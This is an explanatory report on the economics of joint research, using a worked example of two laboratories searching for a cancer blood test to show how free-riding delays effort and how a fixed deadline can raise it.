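# Deadlines in joint research: when a fixed end date makes partners work harder

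## What is joint experimentation, and what does a deadline mean in it?

Joint experimentation is costly search by several partners who will all gain if any one of them succeeds, and who do not know at the outset whether success is possible. Suppose two laboratories want a blood test that detects a certain cancer early. Such a test may be impossible, because the tumour may shed nothing detectable into the blood. Each laboratory pays for its own staff and reagents, and they have agreed that both may use whatever either finds. Finding the test would be a breakthrough, and a laboratory's effort is the rate at which it works towards one.

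Economists usually call joint experimentation "strategic experimentation", because each partner's best plan depends on what it expects the others to do. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016), a survey of the field, describes the standard model, in which several players each face a copy of the same slot machine and learn from one another's results as well as their own. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) gives the examples of health authorities in different jurisdictions trying a new drug and oil companies exploring a site that may be barren. After the first success anywhere, everybody knows that the drug works or that the oil is there.

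The partners in those examples share only information. The two laboratories also share the benefit, because once the test is found, it is worth as much to a laboratory that did nothing as to the one that found it. Bonatti and Hörner (2011) built their model in *Collaborating* around this kind of project. When they presented an early version (Hörner and Bonatti, 2009), they named academic co-authorship and research joint ventures as possible applications. IESE Insight's *Preventing free-riding* treats this free-riding as a practical problem for managers in alliances of firms, universities, research centres and government agencies.

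### What failure teaches

In the simplest models, a breakthrough arrives at random. If the test is possible, each hour of work has the same small chance of producing a breakthrough, no matter how many hours came before, and doubling the effort doubles that chance. If the test is impossible, no amount of work will produce one.

One unit of work is the amount that would produce one breakthrough on average if the project is feasible. Because breakthroughs arrive at random, a unit of work on a feasible project produces at least one breakthrough with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

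Now suppose the laboratories start with a belief of 0.8, meaning that they give the project an 80 percent chance of being feasible. They put in one unit of work and find nothing. Out of 100 projects like theirs, 80 would be feasible and 20 would not. After one unit of work on each, about 51 of the feasible projects would have succeeded, leaving 29 feasible and 20 infeasible projects without a success. Since 29 of these 49 projects are feasible, the laboratories' belief should fall to about 0.6.

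This is Bayes' rule, and it has a compact general form. With a starting belief p₀ and x units of fruitless work, the belief is

p = p₀e⁻ˣ / (1 − p₀ + p₀e⁻ˣ).

This is easier to follow in odds. The laboratories start at 4 to 1 in favour of the project, and each unit without a success multiplies the odds by 0.37.

| Units of work without success | Belief that the project is feasible | Chance that the next unit succeeds |
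|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The last column shows what economists call the hazard rate, the chance that the next unit of work succeeds, given no success so far. It falls even though the laboratories work as well as before, because each failure makes it more likely that there was never anything to find. Külpmann (2015), in *Procrastination and Projects*, gives research and development as a typical case.

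A belief can fall for good reasons and still be on its way to the wrong answer. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, tell the story of the search for planets around other stars. Several teams had been scanning the skies since the 1970s. When Didier Queloz began his doctorate in 1992, a decade of searching had turned up nothing and hopes had sunk accordingly. In 1995 he and his supervisor Michel Mayor found the first one. (Klein and colleagues model the search as a race, in which only the first to succeed collects the prize. That removes the temptation to leave the work to others, so their results about investment do not carry over to the two laboratories. The arithmetic of belief does.)

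### Unseen effort and free-riding

In the table, both laboratories know how much work they have done between them, but in practice they usually do not. Hörner and Skrzypacz compare Bonatti and Hörner's set-up to collaborators in different places whose results appear automatically in a shared online folder. Everyone can see a solution as soon as it exists, but not how many hours the others spent looking for it.

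So each laboratory has to guess how much the other has worked, and its belief depends on that guess. Suppose each was meant to contribute half a unit of work, but one secretly did nothing. Its partner assumes they did a full unit between them, and now holds a belief of 0.60. The idle laboratory knows they did only half a unit, so its belief is 0.71. The partner is too pessimistic and cannot find out, because it cannot tell whether the other laboratory worked and failed or did not work at all.

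A laboratory may stay idle because it pays the full cost of its work but counts only its own gain. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 100 to each of two laboratories and a unit of work costs 20. At a belief of 0.8, a small amount of extra work is worth 80 per unit to the laboratory that does it and another 80 to its partner. Ignoring the partner's gain makes no difference at first, because 80 is far above 20, but it begins to matter as the belief falls. A laboratory that considers only its own gain stops working at a belief of 0.2, where its expected gain per unit is down to 20. For the two together, the work would be worth its cost down to a belief of 0.1.

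This is free-riding, working less because the others' work yields the same benefit. It also affects when the work happens. Even at a belief of 0.8, where a laboratory would willingly do the work if it had to, it may prefer to wait a month. Waiting means the test arrives later, if at all, but the partner may find it in the meantime and save the laboratory money. In these models, procrastination means postponing work for this reason. Bonatti and Hörner found that free-riding both reduces work and delays it.

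To predict how far this goes, economists look for a pair of plans such that neither laboratory could do better by changing its own plan while the other's stayed the same. If the two plans are identical, the pair is a symmetric equilibrium. Such an equilibrium needs no agreement between the laboratories, and it can leave both worse off than if they had both worked harder, even though neither would gain by working harder alone. Keller and colleagues found an example in their own model, where partners do see each other's effort. In the symmetric equilibrium, all search stops at the same belief at which a lone searcher would give up, no matter how many partners share the cost.

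There are also asymmetric equilibria, and Keller and colleagues showed that partners who take turns can do better than partners who all hold back in the same way. But someone has to go first, and two similar laboratories that can't settle who have no obvious way to arrange this. Most work on deadlines therefore focuses on the symmetric case.

In Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn's *Delay and Deadlines* (2014), everyone instead knows that the problem has a solution, but a partner does not know whether the other has already found one and kept quiet. "Belief" here means the probability that the other has not yet succeeded. Each partner is still tempted to let the other do the work.

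### A date, a target, a milestone, a stopping rule

A deadline here is a date, fixed in advance, when the joint project ends, whatever the partners have found by then. Külpmann likewise defines it as a date after which nobody can complete the project. For the two laboratories, it might mean that on 31 December the budget closes, the staff move to other work and nobody looks for the test again.

What people call a deadline at work is usually something milder, a target date by which the partners hope to finish. If they miss it, they explain themselves and carry on. A target date may still help by embarrassing people, but it doesn't limit how long they can work.

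A milestone requires partial progress by a certain point, so it makes no sense in the simplest model of the two laboratories, where a laboratory without a breakthrough has only a list of failures to show. When a project has stages, the best arrangement can combine hard and soft deadlines. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, studied a funder and a worker, where only the worker can see whether an intermediate stage is complete. In the best contract, the funder guarantees support up to a certain date. A worker who reports progress at that date gets a fairly short hard deadline for the rest. A worker who reports none goes on probation, during which the project may end at random at any moment. Madsen (2022), in *Designing Deadlines*, studied a firm that relies on an expert who would like the job to last, and found that the best deadline is hard at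 the outset and softens as the project's performance declines.

A deadline ends a project on a fixed date, whereas a stopping rule ends it once the partners' belief falls below some level. The two are easy to confuse because both end a fruitless project. Under a stopping rule, however, the partners can put off the end by working slowly, because evidence accumulates only when somebody works. Suppose the laboratories start with a belief of 0.8 and agree to stop at 0.2, which takes about 2.8 units of unsuccessful work. If they do one unit a month between them, they stop before the end of the third month. At a quarter of that speed, they stop after about eleven months. Under a three-month deadline, the same slow work would leave them with a belief of 0.65, and they would have to abandon a project that still looks promising.

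### Two reasons to want a deadline

Many people set themselves deadlines because they do not trust themselves. A student means to start her essay on Monday, but when Monday comes she prefers Tuesday. Economists call her present-biased because she gives extra weight to whatever is unpleasant right now. Külpmann notes that the literature on procrastination, in economics and even more in psychology, mostly explains it by weak self-control or some other error of judgement.

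A deadline can help a present-biased person, but setting a good one takes some self-knowledge. Razumovskii (2026) studied interim deadlines for one person working on a single project. Someone who fully understands her present bias would choose the best interim deadline. Someone unaware of it would set none, and someone who only partly understands it may set one that leaves her worse off. Experiments on self-imposed deadlines mostly concern people like these.

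The two laboratories have a different problem. A laboratory that plans in January to do little before June will still think in June that the plan was sensible, given what it expected of its partner. The student puts off her essay even though she works alone, but the laboratories' problem depends on having a partner. In Campbell and colleagues' model, a player with no partner doesn't need a deadline, because she works at the maximum rate from the start until the first breakthrough and then uses the result at once.

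Rational delay also appears in other models. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith studied artificial agents that must together perform an unpleasant action a set number of times before a deadline, and found that a rational agent tends to delay its share. In Külpmann's model, a rational worker puts off some effort even when working alone, because hard work is disproportionately burdensome. The worker starts gently in the hope that the task is easy and speeds up on learning that it is not. Külpmann also calls this procrastination, but this report uses the word only for postponing work because a partner may succeed first.

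Both kinds of deadline are commitment devices, arrangements people make now to remove a choice that would tempt them later. The student wants protection from her own future preferences, while each laboratory wants the other to stop waiting and can get that only by giving up its own chance to wait. This report is about the laboratories' kind of deadline.

### Why would anyone choose less time?

After two units of work without success, the laboratories' belief is 0.35. One more unit would cost them at most 20 and has a 0.22 chance of producing something worth 200 to the pair, an expected gain of 44. A deadline at this moment would therefore stop work that is worth more than twice what it costs. Neither laboratory would want to stop, because the next hour of work is worth its cost even to a laboratory that counts only its own benefit.

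Zhang's *Deadlines in Product Development* starts from the same complaint in industry, where deadlines often feel too harsh because they end many development efforts that are still worth continuing. Zhang studies a firm that pays someone else to do the work. Once doubts about the project have grown, the firm has to offer a generous reward for late success to keep the work going, but that reward also makes it attractive to hold back early on. This gives the firm its own reason to cut the time short.

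Extra time should never hurt a single rational decision-maker. If the laboratory's budget runs until March instead of December, it can still do everything it would have done by December and leave the remaining months unused. By this argument, a deadline on a project worth doing is a pure loss, and only the size of the loss is uncertain.

Campbell and colleagues found that tight deadlines can raise the expected value of what a team finishes, though they note that people often assume the opposite. Bonatti and Hörner likewise concluded that deadlines help reduce free-riding, while better monitoring does not necessarily do so. If they are right, the short argument must fail somewhere when there are two laboratories. It assumes that a laboratory with a March deadline would behave until December just as it would if the deadline were in December, but a laboratory with a partner may have good reason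 to behave differently.

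## Why do partners who share a goal put off the work?

Suppose the two laboratories have no deadline. Bonatti and Hörner's model shows how hard any number of partners would work in this case, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### The model

All n partners start with the same belief p that the project is feasible. At each moment, every partner chooses a rate of work between zero and some maximum. Work costs a partner c per unit. The first breakthrough ends the game and pays 1 to every partner. As before, partners can see breakthroughs but not each other's effort. They prefer earlier gains and discount the future at an annual rate r.

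A partner decides only how much effort to put in. Campbell and colleagues note this as a basic difference from their own model, where a partner who succeeds must also decide whether to tell the others. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, describes the same set-up differently. The project needs a fixed but unknown amount of work, and there is some chance that the amount is infinite. All the partners add to one running total, and it does not matter whose work brings it to the required amount.

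Suppose the two laboratories start with a belief of 0.8 that the project is feasible, a unit of work costs 0.25, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. Each laboratory can do at most one unit of work a year, so a laboratory working at full capacity on a feasible project would need a year on average. The algebra and figures below are reconstructed from these assumptions, not taken from Bonatti and Hörner's proof.

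### When is an hour of work worth its cost?

A laboratory knows the cost of doing a little more work today. The benefit is harder to judge. If the project is feasible, the extra work might produce the test now, a breakthrough worth 1. But if the laboratory takes the day off, it or its partner may still find the test later.

Let G be what a laboratory can expect from simply carrying on, if the project is feasible: the discounted value of a later breakthrough, minus the laboratory's own later costs. Economists call this a continuation value. A breakthrough today gives the laboratory 1 in place of G, so it gains only 1 − G. If the project is infeasible, the extra work just costs money. Work therefore pays only if

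p(1 − G) ≥ c.

The temptation to wait comes entirely from G. Suppose both laboratories planned to work at full effort until their belief fell to 0.25, which would take about fifteen months. At the start, G would be 0.77, so an extra unit of work would be worth 0.8 × 0.23, or about 0.18. That is less than its cost of 0.25, so each laboratory would do better to hold back while the other kept working.

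Suppose instead that a laboratory expects its partner never to work. G is then 0.64, all of it from the laboratory's own later work, and an extra unit now is worth 0.29, so the laboratory should work as hard as it can.

So each laboratory wants to work if the other is idle and to wait if the other is busy. In the symmetric equilibrium, both choose an intermediate level of effort that leaves each indifferent between working and waiting. This requires p(1 − G) = c, so G = 1 − c/p. When the belief p is 0.8, G must be 0.69.

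It remains to find the effort that produces this G. Let u be the effort of each partner. On a feasible project, G must satisfy

rG = nu(1 − G) − cu + dG/dt.

The left side is the annual return that a partner requires on something worth G. On the right, breakthroughs arrive at rate nu and each adds 1 − G, the partner pays cu for its own work, and G itself drifts as time passes. Without a breakthrough, Bayes' rule makes the belief fall at rate p(1 − p)nu, so G = 1 − c/p falls at rate c(1 − p)nu/p. After substitution nearly everything cancels, leaving

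rG = c(n − 1)u.

This has a simple reading. Waiting costs a partner rG, because the prize comes later. Meanwhile the other n − 1 partners do (n − 1)u units of work, each of which saves the partner c. In equilibrium the two are equal. Putting in G = 1 − c/p gives the effort of each partner:

u = r(1/c − 1/p)/(n − 1).

The formula holds while u is below the maximum rate and p is above c. If work cost very little (less than about 0.09 in the example), the laboratories would start at the maximum rate and slow down only later.

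### Less work, and much later

At the start, each laboratory works at a rate of 0.275, just over a quarter of its maximum. Their combined rate is 0.55, about half that of one laboratory working alone.

Without a success, each partner's effort then falls to 0.23 after two years, 0.15 after four and 0.025 after eight. Bonatti and Hörner found more generally that, until the project succeeds, collaboration dwindles but does not cease.

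The two laboratories could not stick to a plan to quit on a date when their belief was still above 0.25. After that date, neither would expect any help from the other, so each would find work worth its cost and carry on. Nor could they keep up a steady pace until the belief reached 0.25. Just before that point, work is barely worth its cost even to a laboratory that expects no help, so the prospect of a little more work from its partner would make it wait. Effort and belief must therefore fall together, with the belief getting closer and closer to 0.25 without reaching it.

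A lone laboratory also stops at 0.25, because it has nobody to wait for and works until p equals c, but it takes only two and a half years to get there. If nothing turns up, the pair and the lone laboratory both do about 2.5 units of work, enough to cut the odds from 4 to 1 in favour to 3 to 1 against. Both have a 73 percent chance of eventually succeeding.

If the laboratories cared about their combined gain, they would count a breakthrough's payoff to all n of them, and they should stop only when their belief falls to c/n, or 0.125 for the pair. Until then, everyone should work at the maximum rate, because delaying worthwhile work gains nothing. Wu (2023) proves this for a more general model in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*. His formula for the stopping point reduces to c/n in the limiting case where a breakthrough brings one payment and changes nothing afterwards. Under this plan,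 the laboratories would finish within twenty months and have a 77 percent chance of success.

Free-riding lowers the pair's chance of eventual success by only four percentage points, but when the project does succeed, the average wait is twenty months in equilibrium, compared with about five under the best plan. Each laboratory's expected gain, after costs, is 0.50 in equilibrium and 0.57 under the best plan. It would be 0.56 if the pair did the same total work as in equilibrium, but all at full speed. Roughly five-sixths of the loss therefore comes from delaying work rather than from giving up too soon, and a deadline might reduce that delay.

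Patience makes this worse, because each laboratory loses less by waiting for the other to do the work. Effort is proportional to the discount rate r, so if the laboratories discounted the future at 5 percent instead of 10, each would work half as hard at any given belief and the average wait would double to forty months.

The laboratories would hold back even if they had no doubt about the project. If both knew that the test was possible, p would stay at 1 and each would work at a steady 0.3, still far below the maximum. Doubt explains why their effort falls over time. Külpmann likewise separates free-riding from the "past-effort effect", the influence of work already done on the value of further work. In Bonatti and Hörner's model that effect is negative, because the hazard rate falls.

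A laboratory that secretly takes a month off, however, goes back to work, because it is now more hopeful than its partner and so sees work as more worthwhile. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe such lapses as self-correcting. Procrastination in this model is a low pace of work that both sides expect.

There is also an asymmetric equilibrium, in which one laboratory works at full effort until its belief reaches 0.25 and the other does nothing. The worker keeps going because it gets no help, and the idler stays out because its partner is already working. Compared with the symmetric equilibrium, the average wait falls to nine months and the laboratories' combined expected payoff rises from 1.01 to 1.08, but the idler gets 0.68 and the worker 0.40.

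### More partners, less work

With five laboratories instead of two, and the same belief, costs and discount rate, each starts at a rate of about 0.07. Their combined starting rate is 0.34, more than a third lower than with two laboratories.

Each partner in a larger team works less, as expected, but the total amount of work also falls. A partner is indifferent between working and waiting only if G, the value of carrying on, is 0.69, whatever the value of n. In a team of five, each laboratory does a fifth of the work instead of half. If the five together kept up the pair's pace, carrying on would be worth more than 0.69 to each of them, and all would rather wait. Only slower progress brings G back down to 0.69.

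| | Combined effort at the start | Success within two years | Eventual success | Expected gain per partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory alone | 1.00 | 69% | 73% | 0.40 |
| Two, in equilibrium | 0.55 | 51% | 73% | 0.50 |
| Five, in equilibrium | 0.34 | 39% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Two, at the team optimum | 2.00 | 77% | 77% | 0.57 |
| Five, at the team optimum | 5.00 | 79% | 79% | 0.69 |

No laboratory in the table is worse off for having partners. A laboratory in a team of five gains more than one working alone because it shares the cost, but it waits much longer for the result. The gap between what the team gets and what it could get widens with every new member.

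Bonatti and Hörner state the result about time directly: the delay until the project succeeds, if it ever does, increases with the number of partners. The formula for effort agrees. It implies an average wait, among projects that succeed, of

(n − 1)c / (nr(1 − c)) years.

That is twenty months for two laboratories and thirty-two for five. It levels off at forty months, however many join.

A larger team does less in total than a smaller team with the same belief about the project, but it can do more at a later date, when their beliefs differ. The five do less work in the early years, so their lack of success is weaker evidence against the project, and they are still fairly hopeful when the two have nearly given up. After six years without a breakthrough, the five together work at a rate of 0.20 and the two at 0.14.

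The eventual chance of success is the same for one, two or five laboratories, and this does not seem to be specific to the symmetric equilibrium. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) gives a related result for two players who share only information and can see each other's choices and results. In every equilibrium, the two give up after exactly as many failed attempts as a lone player would make. The equilibria differ only in when the attempts take place.

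How far this applies to real teams depends on why the extra people are there. In the model, a fifth laboratory brings nothing the first four lacked, and a breakthrough is worth as much to each partner in a team of five as in a team of two. The model doesn't cover a partner who adds a missing skill, which might speed up the search enough to outweigh the extra free-riding.

### Why watching each other need not help

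Bonatti and Hörner warned that letting partners see each other's effort, for example by having the laboratories share timesheets, does not necessarily help. Hörner and Skrzypacz go further in their survey, stating that in the symmetric equilibrium, partners work harder when effort is hidden than when it is visible.

Laboratories shirk more when their partners can see it, because a partner that sees a missed month does more of the later work. Suppose one laboratory does nothing in March. A partner that can't see this becomes too pessimistic, as in the earlier example of secret idleness, while one that can see it stays more hopeful and works harder in April and May. When its idleness is visible, the idle laboratory therefore saves its own money and also gets its partner to do more.

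The size of the effect follows from nearly the same algebra. When effort is hidden, each partner works at the rate rG/(c(n − 1)). When effort is visible, and each partner's plan depends only on the belief they share, V takes the place of G. V is what a partner expects from carrying on when it allows for the chance that the project is infeasible:

V = p − c − c(1 − p) ln[p(1 − c)/((1 − p)c)].

V is always smaller than G, so effort is always lower. For the two laboratories, V starts at 0.43, and each works at a rate of 0.17 instead of 0.275. Their chance of success within two years drops from 51 to 35 percent. Each can expect a gain of 0.43, only slightly more than the 0.40 it could expect alone.

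This comparison supports the survey's account, but it assumes that the partners only adjust their beliefs in response to what they see, and that no one withholds money from a laboratory that shirks.

If the partners can write a contract, being able to observe effort becomes useful. Wu shows that the contract only needs to divide the credit according to how hard each partner was working at the moment of the breakthrough, not according to the full history of their effort.

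Wu also found a contract that works when effort stays hidden, provided that everyone can tell who made the breakthrough. Under this contract, a breakthrough must leave the other partners neither better nor worse off than before. For the two laboratories, this would mean that whoever finds the test charges the other the test's full value, so neither would gain by waiting for the other. If the charge is so high that a breakthrough leaves the others worse off, partners work too much and keep failing projects going for fear that someone else will get there first. Partners who agreed at the start that both may use whatever either finds have ruled out such a charge.

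Monitoring can also help on its own when the only news that can arrive is bad. In Bonatti and Hörner's model the only possible news is good, so partners get discouraged when none comes. But partners who are testing a treatment and watching for a serious side effect are encouraged when none appears. If one of them visibly does less, the others have less reassurance and do less themselves, which punishes the shirking. Hörner and Skrzypacz report that visible effort therefore leads to more work in this case.

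Something similar happens when a team gets regular progress reports. *Uncertainty-driven cooperation* (Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya, 2020) studies partners who cannot see each other's effort but receive noisy feedback, which improves when they work harder or when the project is more promising. Unlike the laboratories, each partner has an added reason to work hard, because good feedback keeps the others optimistic and optimistic partners do more. But the others also come to expect more from the partner who encouraged them. That partner knows the good feedback came partly from its own extra work and doesn't share their optimism, so it does less than they expect, and the next feedback is worse than they expected. The paper finds that a manager can sometimes get more work out of such a team by withholding feedback, for instance throughout the final phase of the project.

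## How does a deadline raise effort, and how long should it be?

Suppose the two laboratories now agree to stop all work on the test at a date T, whatever they have found by then. Nothing else changes, so their starting belief is still 0.8 and a unit of work still costs 0.25. The assumptions of Bonatti and Hörner's model show why this deadline makes the laboratories work harder. The algebra and figures again come from those assumptions, not from the paper's propositions.

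### Less to wait for

Working is worthwhile for a laboratory when p(1 − G) ≥ c, where G is what it can expect from carrying on if the project is feasible. On the last day before the deadline, the laboratories can do almost no work later, so G is close to zero. Each laboratory then works as long as its belief p is above 0.25, just as it would without a partner.

Further from the deadline, G depends on how hard everyone will work in the time left. Suppose all n partners will work at the maximum rate m until the end. On a feasible project, breakthroughs arrive at rate nm and each is worth 1 to every partner, while a partner pays cm for its own work. A partner therefore gains at rate m(n − c) while the search lasts. Discounting, and the chance that the search has already succeeded, shrink this at rate r + nm. With τ years left,

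G = m(n − c)(1 − exp(−(r + nm)τ)) / (r + nm).

For the two laboratories, G is 0.13 with one month left, 0.34 with three months left and 0.54 with six. With no deadline, it would be 0.83. At a belief of 0.8, work is worthwhile only if G is at most 0.69, so the laboratories are willing to work at full effort only if the deadline is near enough.

Extra months at the end of a joint project can hurt it, because each laboratory then expects more work from its partner later and has more reason to wait at the beginning.

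### The longest deadline that keeps everyone working

The full-effort deadline is the longest deadline under which every partner works at the maximum rate from start to end. At the start there are T years left and the belief is p₀, so the condition for full effort is

1 − c/p₀ ≥ m(n − c)(1 − exp(−(r + nm)T)) / (r + nm).

The right side grows with T, and the full-effort deadline is the value of T that makes the two sides equal. For the laboratories, the left side is 0.6875 and the right side is 0.833 × (1 − exp(−2.1T)). They are equal when exp(−2.1T) = 0.175, which gives T = 0.83 years, or about ten months.

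The condition must also hold on every later date. As time passes without a success, each partner has less to gain by waiting for the other's work, but the project also looks less promising. In the example, the first effect is stronger. Halfway to the deadline, working is worthwhile if G is at most 0.61, and G is 0.48. At the deadline, the limit is 0.42 and G is zero.

The same holds for any number of partners. At the start of a full-effort deadline, the gap between the limit and G widens at the rate mc(n − 1) − r(1 − c/p₀). This rate is positive whenever partners would begin below full effort without a deadline, and in that case the gap keeps widening until the end. Partners who are willing to work at full effort on the first day will therefore be willing throughout.

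Nor can a laboratory gain by secretly taking time off, because such lapses correct themselves here just as they do without a deadline.

### What happens when the deadline is far away

If the laboratories allow themselves two years instead, they cannot both plan to work at full effort from the start, because G would be 0.82 and each would prefer to wait. In the symmetric equilibrium, effort falls from 0.275 to 0.25 of the maximum over the first sixteen months, and then both laboratories jump to full effort for the last eight.

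During those sixteen months, the laboratories behave as they would with no deadline. The effort formula for that case was derived from the condition that each partner is indifferent between working and waiting, and it does not include T. The laboratories switch to full effort when working that way until the deadline is worth as much to each of them as continuing the slow, open-ended search.

With a four-year deadline, the sprint lasts only the final four months. By then the laboratories have failed for more than three and a half years, and their belief has fallen to 0.42. Work is less attractive in itself, so even modest help from the partner is enough to make a laboratory wait.

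Campbell and colleagues proved that the same two phases occur in a simpler benchmark case. Two partners know that the project is feasible, both see any success at once, and each period of delay lowers their payoff by a fixed amount. If the deadline is short enough, they work at full effort throughout. Otherwise they work at a low, steady rate and then switch to full effort. Since neither partner becomes discouraged, their effort does not decline in the first phase, and the full-effort phase lasts equally long whether the deadline is two years away or ten.

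The sudden jump comes from assuming that each unit of work costs the same however fast a partner works. When work is just worth its cost, any pace suits a partner equally well, and when it is clearly worth it, the partner works as fast as possible. In Külpmann's model, cost rises with the square of effort, so the same work costs more when done in less time. Partners in that model speed up gradually and are still speeding up when the deadline arrives, which he calls a "last-minute rush". He notes that Bonatti and Hörner's equilibrium has no such rush. This is consistent with the jump because he defines a rush as effort that keeps rising up to the deadline, and a laboratory already working at its maximum rate cannot speed up.

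He also found a rush before the deadline in the plan that would be best for the whole team. So a burst of work before a deadline does not by itself show that people were leaving the work to one another.

### Speed in exchange for eventual success

Under the ten-month deadline, the laboratories do 1.66 units of work between them and have a 65 percent chance of finding the test. Without a deadline, they would have only a 29 percent chance by the same date and would need about three years and seven months to reach 65 percent. When the project succeeds, the average wait is less than four months with the deadline and twenty months without it.

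Laboratories without a deadline, however, carry on and have a 73 percent chance of eventually succeeding. A deadline lowers that chance by eight percentage points, entirely because of cases in which the test was possible but the laboratories ran out of time.

If the partners find nothing, their belief at the deadline is 0.43, above the 0.25 at which a lone laboratory would stop. So they abandon a project that either would continue alone, and they will be tempted to extend the date. The same is true of every full-effort deadline in the model, because the gap between the limit and G starts at zero and widens. G is zero at the deadline, so the limit, 1 − c/p, must still be positive there, which means p is above c.

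### Why the partners themselves gain so little

Although the deadline speeds up the work considerably, it raises each laboratory's expected gain by only about 1.5 percent, from 0.503 to 0.510. The best plan for the pair would give each 0.570, so the deadline recovers only about a ninth of what they lose to free-riding.

Without a deadline, each laboratory is indifferent between working and waiting at the start, which requires G to be 0.6875. The full-effort deadline is the longest one that keeps the laboratories willing to work, so they are again indifferent at the start, and G is again 0.6875. A feasible project is therefore worth the same to each laboratory in both cases.

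Separating the prize from the cost of getting it helps explain this. When the laboratories share the work equally, each bears a cost of 0.125 for every unit of work the pair does, and on a feasible project each unit brings each laboratory 1 on average. The cost is therefore one-eighth of the discounted prize, whatever their pace. If G is the same, the discounted prize must also be the same, at 0.79. On a feasible project, the deadline replaces a 92 percent chance of success spread over many years with an 81 percent chance of success within ten months. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the two are worth the same.

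The laboratories can therefore gain only if the project is infeasible, because the deadline reduces the work they waste on it. Without a deadline they would eventually do about 2.5 units of useless work between them, and with it they do 1.66. They also do this work sooner, which offsets part of the saving. In present value, each laboratory wastes 0.199 on an infeasible project instead of 0.236. The project has a one in five chance of being infeasible, so the expected saving is about 0.007 per laboratory.

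Campbell and colleagues attribute the benefit of a deadline in Bonatti and Hörner's model to faster learning. Partners who work too little are also slow to learn whether the project is feasible, and a deadline speeds this up. The example partly fits this account. After ten months without success, the believed probability that the project is feasible is 0.43 with the deadline and 0.72 without it. But the saving comes from the laboratories stopping after a third less work than they would otherwise have done, not from faster learning on its own.

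A deadline does not make the partners better off if they have no doubt about the project. Suppose both laboratories know that the test is possible. Their full-effort deadline is then about thirteen months, and each can expect a gain of 0.75, the same as with no deadline. They would get the test sooner on average, but there would be an 11 percent chance that they abandon it despite knowing it is possible. A shorter deadline would leave them worse off. Campbell and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their benchmark, where a deadline removes much of the free-riding but still cannot make the partners better off.

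If the laboratories started with a belief of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the full-effort deadline would still raise each one's expected gain by only 1.4 percent. With the original belief and costs, the improvement would stay below 2 percent even if they could work arbitrarily fast.

The asymmetric equilibrium, in which one laboratory does all the work, would still give the pair more in total (1.08) than the deadline does (1.02), but with a deadline the two laboratories share the work equally.

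### Too short and too long

The table gives the outcome for the two laboratories under several deadlines.

| Deadline | Full effort begins | Success within ten months | Eventual success | Expected gain per partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | At the start | 51% | 51% | 0.409 |
| Nine months | At the start | 62% | 62% | 0.493 |
| Ten months (full-effort deadline) | At the start | 65% | 65% | 0.510 |
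| One year | After two months | 60% | 66% | 0.509 |
| Two years | After sixteen months | 29% | 69% | 0.506 |
| Four years | After forty-four months | 29% | 72% | 0.503 |
| None | Never | 29% | 73% | 0.503 |

In general, not only for these numbers, the full-effort deadline is best for the partners. With a shorter deadline, everybody already works at the maximum rate, so a little more time adds more work. That work is worthwhile for the team as long as the belief is above c/n. At the full-effort deadline the belief is still above c, so stopping any earlier gives up worthwhile work.

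If the deadline is longer, the value of a feasible project stays where it was, because the partners are indifferent at the start under every such deadline. Only the waste on an infeasible project changes, and it increases with T. To see this, let A be the discounted amount of work that one partner does during the final sprint if the project is infeasible, and B the expected discounted amount if it is feasible, when a success may cut the sprint short. Some algebra shows that delaying the sprint adds to the waste exactly when

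B > A / (1 + nA).

The two sides are nearly equal for a very short sprint, and they approach the same limit, m/(r + nm), for a very long one. The left side is always larger in between, so a longer deadline is always worse, and having no deadline is worst.

These results compare only symmetric equilibria and assume that partners without a deadline would start below their maximum rate. If partners minded the work so little that they all started at full effort anyway, the first day would no longer be the hardest and the formula for the full-effort deadline would not apply.

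The figures here are specific to the example, in which a deadline that is too short does much more harm than one that is too long. A deadline only two weeks too short eliminates the entire gain, and the laboratories would be better off with none. A deadline two months too long loses only about a tenth of the gain, and even a two-year deadline keeps about 40 percent of it.

This matters because whoever sets the date has to guess p₀ and c. Suppose the laboratories put the cost of work at 0.30 when it is really 0.25. The formula then gives them eight and a half months, and each can expect 0.481, clearly less than without a deadline. If they underestimate the cost by the same amount, the formula gives them almost a year, and they keep about nine-tenths of the gain. Partners who want a deadline for their own benefit and are unsure of these values should choose a later date.

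### Who gains from the speed

A deadline may also matter to people outside the team, such as a funder or the patients waiting for the test. Campbell and colleagues point out that an outsider who can choose the deadline may have different preferences from the partners and care mainly about how soon the project finishes or how good the result is.

In the two laboratories' case, whether an outsider gains from the deadline depends on how impatient that outsider is. Suppose a funder values a breakthrough at 1 and, for simplicity, ignores the laboratories' costs. If the funder also discounts the future at 10 percent, it neither gains nor loses, because the discounted prize is the same with or without the deadline. A funder who discounts at 30 percent gains about a fifth, from 0.49 to 0.59. One who discounts at 2 percent loses, from 0.71 to 0.64, because it is willing to wait for the eight percentage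 points' higher chance of a breakthrough without the deadline.

So an outsider benefits from the deadline only if they are more impatient than the partners. This may often be true, since someone who needs the test next year has little use for a good chance of getting it in five years. The ten-month deadline more than doubles the chance that the test exists after ten months.

Whether the deadline helps patients depends largely on how long the test would stay useful. Suppose patients value each year of use equally until a better technology makes the test obsolete. If that happens less than about twelve years after the search begins, patients can expect more years of use with the deadline. If it happens later, they can expect more years of use when the laboratories search slowly and give up less often.

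A long deadline may not help an outsider who wants quick results. The two-year deadline in the table does not change the chance of success within ten months, and after a year the laboratories will have made the same progress as they would have without it.

### How the best date depends on the team

The full-effort deadline is longer when the project is more promising or the work is cheaper. It is eleven and a half months with a starting belief of 0.9 and about seven with 0.6. When work costs 0.20 per unit, it is almost twelve months. A hopeful partner with low costs has more to gain from working now, so it has to expect more help before it will wait.

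Patience has little effect on the full-effort deadline. If the laboratories discounted the future at 5 percent instead of 10, it would shorten only from ten months to nine and a half. But because patient partners search so slowly without a deadline, the same deadline speeds them up much more than it does impatient partners.

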